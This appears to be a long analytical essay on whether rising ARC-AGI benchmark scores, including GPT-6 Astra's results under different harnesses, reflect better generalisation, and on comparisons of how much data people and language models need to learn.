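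A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can use what it has worked out about a game only if the harness sends that information with each move. The Standard harness sends a record of recent moves and the notes the model wrote in its replies. It discards the private reasoning that current models produce before they reply after every move. In July, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 screens at most.

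The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and returns it to the model at the next move. When the record gets too long, the model summarises it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI argued for using private reasoning and compaction in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its researchers concluded from the model's attempts that it was working out the game again at each move, because it had a record of its past moves but not of the reasons for them. With both features switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex use the same settings, and that it trains its models to work this way.

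ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning a model does.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
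| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a summary of earlier play may explain much of the gain. ARC Prize reports single runs, so the differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores are probably due to chance.

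*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same memory features in OpenAI's own experiment, though this was on the public games, so the harness alone cannot produce a score near 100%.

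ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game. The model must decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions. According to the paper, there is also reason to distrust harnesses in general, because people can build their own understanding of the games into them, and the score then partly measures the designers' intelligence.

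As evidence, the paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model's score on bp35 stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to games their designers have not seen. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither game was among the three used to develop the harness, and 12 of the 14 people who tried bp35 failed to beat it.

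It is reasonable to worry about hidden human help in harnesses built for the test. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Contest entries are also built for the test. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% on the private games. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It has the model keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs.

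That worry applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for the games. Chollet accepted this in his reply to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

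The Provider Adapter score seems the better guide to whether a language model can cope with an unfamiliar game. The people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a model without that memory is at a disadvantage. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies and shows how well a model can manage with only its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the Standard harness, although Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter.

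### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency (how few moves a player needs) to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that the strongest models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they grasp the rules, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

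The baseline is demanding in that it excludes everyone who failed the level. Only four of the 11 people who tried the game s5i5 finished its eighth and last level, so that level's baseline comes from those four. But the baseline is lenient in that people played against the clock and earned $5 for finishing a game but nothing for saving moves. Some might have used fewer moves if they had been paid to. If ARC Prize's tests followed the arrangement OpenAI describes, Astra, like the human players, had no information about how it would be scored, but it was not under the same time pressure.

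Action efficiency also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that payment was for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

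## Whether higher puzzle scores show better generalisation

Nobody disputes that scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen, but a score can rise for reasons other than better generalisation. The inference from one to the other has three premises:

1. The tasks are new to the system.
2. Stored skill is not enough to solve them.
3. Nothing else explains the higher score, so the system must be generalising better.

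Critics have objected to all three. They argue that models were trained on very similar puzzles, that narrow programs can solve many of the tasks, and that o3 needed a very large amount of computing to reach its score.

### Computing power

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) made the complaint about computing in a Twitter thread. He calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, over 1,024 attempts of about 137 pages each. His ten-year-old child could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. Ord granted that o3's result was something, "but not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

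Published estimates of what this cost differ by a factor of ten, although the amount of computing is the same in all of them. ARC Prize counted 5.7 billion tokens over 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle, which agrees with Ord's 43 million words. OpenAI had not published a price for the model, so ARC Prize borrowed prices from other models and revised its estimate twice.

| Date of estimate | Price used | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
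|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First estimate | $20 | $3,000 |
| March 2025 | That of o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model | $200 | $30,000 |
| December 2025 | That of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |

Ord extrapolated the $30,000 figure. ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper run tenfold, and Ord assumed that the estimate for the expensive run should rise by the same factor. The figure of about $4,500 is better, because o3-pro is much more similar to the model than o1-pro is. None of these figures is what OpenAI spent.

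o3 had to settle on an answer without being told which of its attempts were right, so it was not solving puzzles by trying everything, as a program with no intelligence could with enough computing. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and raising the number of attempts to 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing, added only 12 points.

Nobody has run tobycrisford's imagined experiment of giving GPT-3 unlimited attempts, but *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a similar one. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 model 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. Even under this generous rule, the gains from each further run shrank, and the share of problems solved appeared to level off below 50%. Repetition helps a model find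 answers it is already capable of producing, and a weak model can produce few of them.

Ord also objected that, at $200 per puzzle, o3's result was barely above the trend set by OpenAI's earlier o1 models, so extra spending alone might explain it. The latest estimate undermines this objection because it puts the cheaper run back near the original $20 per puzzle, and Ord had thought that o3 did break the trend at that price. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released was also much cheaper to run. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, it scored about twice the 30% at which earlier models of its type had stalled, and simply scaling up those models would not easily explain the difference.

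The complaint about the number of attempts mostly doesn't apply to later models. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per puzzle. That beats o3's best score at about 1/2,400 of the cost. They attribute much of the fall in cost to models making fewer attempts in parallel, which suggests that high scores never required so many attempts.

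These prices cover only the computing a model uses during the test. A company can also spend heavily beforehand by training the model on puzzles like those in the test.

### Practice on similar puzzles

OpenAI used 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. Chollet published these puzzles for training, and every puzzle has its own rule, so Ord wrongly makes this sound like cheating when he calls them part of the "public test set". Still, OpenAI never released a score for a version without this training, so nobody outside the company knows how much the training helped.

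The evidence about later models is more indirect. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or saying that the digits stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct ARC colour code. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They think models now "overfit" to the first two tests, even though the scored puzzles are secret, because the public and secret puzzles are so alike. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. AI companies did have a motive, since four leading ones reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025.

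A small experiment in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the public evaluation puzzles from both tests and replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark. The rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially. They concluded that the model had adapted too closely to the digits and might be exploiting numerical shortcuts. However, the puzzles were public, so these grids may have been in the model's training data, and the drop on secret puzzles could be smaller.

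Training on similar puzzles matters a great deal for small systems. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, was trained on 3.26 million samples, which came from machine-made puzzles and altered copies of puzzles. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a coding agent write programs that produce endless new examples of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, then trained the same network on different collections of puzzles. Examples matched to ARC-AGI-2 raised the score on that test more than anything else they tried.

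The developer mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, believes that the same is true of language models. On ARC-AGI-2, models straight out of pre-training stayed in single digits, while those with further training scored higher. From this, mvakde concludes that the gains must come from the later training, probably from machine-made ARC puzzles, and that models are learning to solve ARC puzzles and nothing more general. The inference about later training is sound, but the role of ARC puzzles is a guess. Later training also includes a great deal of mathematics and programming, which might improve many kinds of reasoning, and the scores alone cannot show which material produced the gains.

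Critics also point out that scores have collapsed with each new version of the test. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whatever method a system used, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations". The leading language models in their survey fell by less, from 93.0% to 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 96% to 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Some fall was inevitable because ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too. In studies that the survey cites, the average person solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

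Scores fell much further on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the hidden games. At least in ARC Prize's Standard harness, very little of what earlier models had learned from static puzzles showed in an unfamiliar game.

Within six months of the launch, though, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, and far more with its maker's own memory features. The hidden games have their own rules, so a model could not have reached that score by memorising the public ones. Astra's notes don't look like remembered solutions either. According to ARC Prize, they recorded the objects in each game, how the objects affected one another and which moves to make next, in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. For example, "extend8 to3" was one step in a plan for a game with sliding parts.

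This is good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence against practice on similar games. A company could build thousands of small games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model on them, which would make the hidden games less new to it. No published evidence shows whether OpenAI did this. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions one success outside the format, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. But this is a single anecdote, and the game is a sequel to one the model probably knew well.

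### What small solvers can do

Solving the puzzles is not much evidence of general ability, because several narrow programs, some of them tiny, can solve them.

AlexNot contains no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the shortest program that reproduces the example grids with the fewest errors. It starts with candidate programs, varies them and keeps the better ones, while hand-written routines that detect basic patterns guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. NVARC alone had scored 24% on the private puzzles, and the two systems combined reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

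Other developers trained small networks from scratch, without any text. One, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), repeatedly revises a draft answer. Another, by mvakde, is a transformer, the same basic design as a language model.

| System | Size or method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights, trained on one puzzle at a time | 20–34% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
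| mvakde's network | Trained in 1.5 hours on one graphics card | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | — | 13.33% |
| Network in the 2026 contest | 76 million weights | — | 35.69% |

The model sizes can be misleading. mvakde points out that TRM also trains more than 100 million numbers used to identify the puzzle it is working on, and thinks this makes TRM more like a lookup table.

These networks also prepare for the test differently from a language model. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that networks like TRM never see a puzzle's examples alongside the question. Instead, the developers add the test puzzles' examples to the training data and turn each puzzle into 1,000 variants by rotating, reflecting and recolouring its grids. This is legitimate because the network never sees the answer to the test question, but it has already trained on the puzzle it is asked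 to solve. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of the original score depended on what the network had learned from other puzzles.

A system can evidently solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, and over a third of ARC-AGI-2, without being able to do anything else. So a score in that range does not show broad ability, whether in a tiny network or a language model. This counts against treating a few points on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 as the first sign of general intelligence.

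Case and Danger are more generous, concluding that symbolic search "can exhibit non-trivial fluid intelligence". As evidence that the method is not limited to puzzles, they built a variant that rediscovers known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements. That is a fair point, but on Chollet's account some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the pattern detectors, because their knowledge was in the program before it was run on any puzzles.

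Language models now score above 90% on both tests. None of the small solvers comes close, though one may eventually. The 2026 network scored more than four times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as TRM had a year earlier, so the range that narrow systems can cover is growing.

### Failures of perception

People who think well of language models object that models often failed the tests because they misread the grids, and would have found the rule if they had seen the shapes properly. The puzzles that models missed tended to have very large grids, and in a game the model must also keep track of a long series of screens.

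ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as rows of digits, so a model has to recover a square or a diagonal line from text. People would find a 30 by 30 grid harder to read as digits than as a picture. Models also have trouble with pictures. In an early round of testing for *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, 61.8% of the questions on counting and 24.6% of those on recognising contours received no correct answer from any model. ARC puzzles require both skills.

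*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for questions that most people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

If this is right, the low scores of 2025 understated how well models could reason, and some of the later rise could be due to better reading of the grids, with no change in the ability to work out a rule. The experiment with symbols is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5.2 may have done worse because it had practised on digits, or because a grid of punctuation marks is harder for it to read.

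However, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing its memory settings. The model and the screens were the same, so a good part of its earlier failure was not caused by poor perception.

### The comparison with IQ tests

ARC puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ testing in which a person completes a pattern of shapes. Completing patterns is not very useful in itself, but psychologists care about it because people who are good at it tend to be good at many other kinds of mental work. Twenty minutes of testing therefore helps predict how a person will cope with a new job. The test has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

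This relationship holds for people, but it need not hold for machines. It can fail even for a person, since psychologists would not trust the score of someone who had practised on thousands of matrices. AlexNot solves some puzzles that many adults cannot solve, but it cannot hold a conversation or plan a meal.

*PotARCin* (2026) examines validity by testing the same rule in several ways, using the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Besides producing the usual output grid, a model faces five further tests of each rule, called definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. The models ran at a low reasoning effort setting.

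| Model | Correct output grid | Passed all five further tests | Expected if the five results were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |

The large gap between the first two columns suggests that a model can produce a correct grid without being able to do everything else that fully understanding the rule would allow. But the models also passed all five tests more often than they would have if the skills were unrelated. Gemini's result of 58.2% is about halfway between the 40.0% expected from unrelated skills and the maximum possible, 75.9%, which was its score on its weakest test, classification. It seems to have understood many of the rules well enough to use them in different ways, and to have had a patchier grasp of the rest. People can also apply rules that they would struggle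 to define, so perfect consistency may be too much to expect.

The argument about validity applies to low scores as well as high ones. Anyone who says that these puzzles don't measure generalisation in a machine should not have used o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that it barely generalised. The small solvers score fairly well with no general intelligence at all, so it is hard to defend discounting only the high scores by saying that general intelligence is necessary for a high score but not sufficient. A better defence is that any generally intelligent system should pass, so a system that fails is not generally intelligent. That is reasonable as a claim about AGI, but failing doesn't show whether a system generalises better or worse than the one before it.

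An IQ test is informative because its scores correlate with other abilities. Puzzle scores could be informative about language models in the same way, if models that score higher also do better on new problems of a completely different kind.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical problems that were unsolved when a model was trained are useful for testing generalisation because the model cannot have memorised their solutions.

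AI systems have solved many open mathematical problems in 2026. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists fields in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results on long-standing problems, including group theory, coding theory and high-dimensional geometry. A bigger result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues mention the work only as a reported formalisation (a version that a computer can check) of the generalised hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed the proof of both the original and the generalised form.

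A list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails. OpenAI had admitted trying other major problems without success but had not said how many, and in September eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that "the missing number is the denominator". In October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts from a later model, and Retraction Watch described them as containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

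A benchmark with a fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 for their interest and apparent difficulty. If a person solved any one of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

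Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a persuasive but faulty argument gets no credit. Of the five models tested at the launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. Many further attempts, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, raised Astra's total to only five.

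Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. All the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from no later than June, before any of the solutions existed.

Models still fail on most of this list, but that is weak evidence against their ability to generalise, because every mathematician who had tried these problems had failed too. The two problems that Astra solved within the budget are stronger evidence than the 66 it missed, because their solutions were new to the model, its developers and everyone else. This meets Chollet's standard for developer-aware generalisation more clearly than any ARC puzzle does.

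A sceptic can fairly say that only the answers were new, since proving theorems is a familiar task for these models and a new proof may combine known techniques in an order nobody had tried. The same is true of most new proofs by people. Chollet and colleagues described a more serious limitation before most of these results appeared. They argued that AI reasoning works reliably where the training data covers the subject well and the system can check whether it is right. Mathematics is about the best case on both counts. Success there shows that models can go well beyond their training examples, but not that they could do so in a subject with little written material and no way to check an answer.

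### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models that prove new theorems also make mistakes a child would notice. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions of this sort, arranged in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family at least some of the time. When the researchers required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and across the variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Some of the smaller models did very badly, with one scoring 18.6%.

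Part of this fall is just arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The rest of the fall looks like evidence that models have not really understood the questions, since someone who can count mugs in one picture can count them in the next. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The best models would presumably do better on everyday questions in general.

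The exam measures reliability more than generalisation. A model that gets a question right one day and wrong the next has the ability but uses it inconsistently. If it consistently solves one version of a question and fails a slightly different one, the problem is closer to weak local generalisation. Both kinds of error matter a lot to someone who wants to rely on the model. Neither cancels the evidence from mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, however many other attempts fail.

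### Which explanations survive

Models now achieve their scores on the static puzzles at too low a cost for brute-force computing to be the explanation. Memorisation also does not explain their success on hidden games or previously unsolved problems.

Practice on similar puzzles could well explain part of the rise in scores, especially on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Only the AI companies could show how much, by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like material and one without, and publishing both scores. Better perception probably explains some of the rise too, and nobody has measured that effect either.

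Even so, practice and perception are unlikely to account for all of the rise in scores. Practice on coloured grids does not explain the mathematical results, which came from the same generation of models that mastered the hidden games. Some improvement in generalisation is by far the simplest explanation for both, but the scores do not measure how large that improvement is. A rise from 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 does not mean that models generalise thirty times as well, or even twice as well, because the scale counts solved puzzles and an unknown share of those became easier through practice.

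## How much data people and language models need

The ARC-AGI tests and the open mathematical problems show what a trained model can do with a new task, but not how much data it was trained on, which is the other half of the dispute.

To compare data efficiency exactly, let N(L, T, s) be the smallest amount of data learner L needs to reach score s on task T. If one learner needs 100 hours of data and another needs 10,000, the first is 100 times as data-efficient on that task at that score. A fair comparison has to fix the task, the score, what each learner knew at the start, and what counts as data. Most comparisons of people with language models fail to fix at least one of these.

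### Training data, data in context and computing

Three different quantities come up in these arguments, and writers often mix them up:

- Training data is everything developers use to set a model's weights.
- Data in context is what a trained model reads in its prompt in order to pick up a new task.
- Computing is the number of calculations a model performs, in training or in use.

When o3 solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the data in its context was a few pairs of grids. The millions of words it wrote while reasoning count as computation rather than data, because they gave it no new information about the puzzle.

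Computing can partly replace data. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a discussion site, argues that most of the apparent gap between people and AI comes from unfair comparisons. It notes that, for the same amount of computing, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text.

### The gap in words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the most advanced models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this "close to a million fold difference".

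The ratio is mostly below a million. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Patel's figure for people is also slightly low, since 18 years of 16-hour days at 2,000 words an hour makes 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens. The LessWrong essay lists training sets of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens for open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, which is roughly 50,000 to 140,000 times what a person takes in over those 18 years.

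In a May 2026 conversation among four leaders of Google's Gemini project, one gave a much lower figure, saying that human learning is a thousand times as efficient as an LLM's because a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model trains on trillions. Some accounts credit this to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes it to Noam Shazeer, though its speaker labels are not always consistent.

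A billion words is close to the figure from Patel's rate, which gives about 930 million over 80 years. The two estimates differ mainly in how much text they assume the model was trained on. A ratio of one thousand implies a trillion words of training text, but 40 trillion tokens is about 30 trillion words, which gives a ratio of 30,000.

| Estimate | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, as stated | 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | "Close to a million" |
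| Gemini conversation, as stated | 1 billion words in a lifetime | Trillions of words | 1,000 |
| Recalculated to adulthood | 280 million tokens | 15–40 trillion tokens | 50,000–140,000 |
| Recalculated over a lifetime | 1 billion words | 11–30 trillion words | 11,000–30,000 |

The recalculated ratios are close to Frank's. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data for large language models as for children.

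These figures compare the data each learner used, which may be far more than it needed. Developers use so much text partly because it is plentiful, and the resulting models cover more languages, law and medicine than any one person knows. A better test would give a child and a model the same amount of language. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports roughly this comparison. According to Frank, whom it quotes, toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is "a nonsense generator" after 30 million. This shows that children need less data than GPT-2 to learn language, but not how much less, and GPT-2 is an old model.

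### Games and driving

Estimates for other skills vary just as widely. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, calculates that people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did. The calculation compares AlphaStar's 60,000 years of play against itself with 23 years of practice for a professional, a deliberate overestimate that assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35. The LessWrong essay estimates AlphaStar's playing time from the technical details of its training and gets about 13,300 years. That would reduce the ratio to about 580, still using Bouchard's overestimate of human practice.

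Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting all 16 years of earlier life as training, he puts the total three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

This is plausible for Tesla. The LessWrong essay reports that customers have driven 10 billion miles with Tesla's system under their supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or roughly 3,600 times the 93,000 hours a person is awake in their first 16 years. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to only about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company necessarily trains on all the miles driven on roads, and both want a much better driver than a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

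The LessWrong essay objects that nobody really learns to drive in a few dozen hours, because a teenager already understands roads, objects and other people. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees but points out that no existing general-purpose learning program could do the same. He argues that if one could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and reading, somebody would have used it to build a self-driving car, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

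The essay's author replies that the network also has to fit on the car's computer, which in current Teslas has only 16 gigabytes of memory, but agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes's argument seems right about present methods, although it does not give a number for the gap.

### Evolution as earlier training

A common objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain, so counting from birth leaves out most of the data. One of the Gemini leaders raised this in their conversation, and the answer was that the "source code is actually quite small". Patel likewise points out that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

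The genome is even smaller if stored efficiently. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter needs two bits and the total is about 750 megabytes. The genome therefore cannot contain anything like a full set of trained weights.

The genome could still contain a short set of instructions that makes learning much faster. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process. Curiosity may be one such goal. The LessWrong essay cites Agent57, a game-playing program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including some that earlier programs had failed at because rewards were so rare.

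An experiment described in the same essay shows how much people rely on what they already know. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects by sight. People then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. However, the result doesn't separate the knowledge players inherited from what they had learned during their lives, which counts as data.

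In a Hacker News discussion of Patel's essay, the commenter orbital-decay argued that the genome is the wrong place to look, because people also inherit knowledge from parents and society. A student can learn new mathematics quickly because generations of mathematicians have worked out how to express it. That is true, but this knowledge reaches the student through speech and writing, which the word count already includes, and language models learn from the same writing.

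Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He says AI companies use at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and that the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. This argument is stronger than the one about the genome, because the model already has its general education. But Patel's evidence is largely job listings from companies that supply such data. The listings show what AI companies buy, which may be more than a model needs.

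### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from much more than words. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, stresses that they combine information from all their senses and create new chances to learn by exploring their surroundings.

Counting this information makes the gap much smaller. Patel estimates that a person's sensory data up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has had 400 times as much data as a person.

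The LessWrong essay measures data in bits and finds that a child receives more than a language model. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. After allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, this comes to about 300 terabytes over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12. Forty trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes. Nobody has established the right way to convert what a child sees into tokens, so neither estimate is very reliable.

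Both Patel and Byrnes reply that people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks that over 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure and that the method of calculation is controversial. If he is right, a blind child receives under 3 terabytes by age 12, and the model again has more data, by a factor of more than 25. The LessWrong essay's guess, however, is that the other senses together provide about as much information as sight, in which case a blind child would still receive more data than the model. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that many models train on.

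Blind people become intelligent without all that visual data, so it isn't necessary for intelligence. This does not show that words are enough, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks to people who respond. Frank's possible explanations for the gap include children's use of several senses and the social, interactive nature of their input. So the kind of data may matter more than the amount.

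Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no figures, and a deaf child who grows up among fluent signers may take in as much language as a hearing child.

### Replay and imagination

People can learn from the same experience several times by remembering it, or by imagining how it might have gone differently. If that counts as extra data, people use more data than the estimates suggest.

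Machines can do something similar. EfficientZero V2, another system that the LessWrong essay describes, learns to predict how a game will respond, plans its moves using these predictions, and goes back over its old games to learn more from them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. On some others it did far worse than people, scoring 100 points on Private Eye against their 70,000 or so.

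There is similar evidence for language. A Russian news report, *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026), describes a neural network that was given two years of a child's experience but learned no words until it could revisit earlier parts of that experience.

Byrnes doubts that replay makes the comparison fairer. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games and had played the rest "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. He also points out that someone replaying a memory takes in little new information, so replay takes the place of other data.

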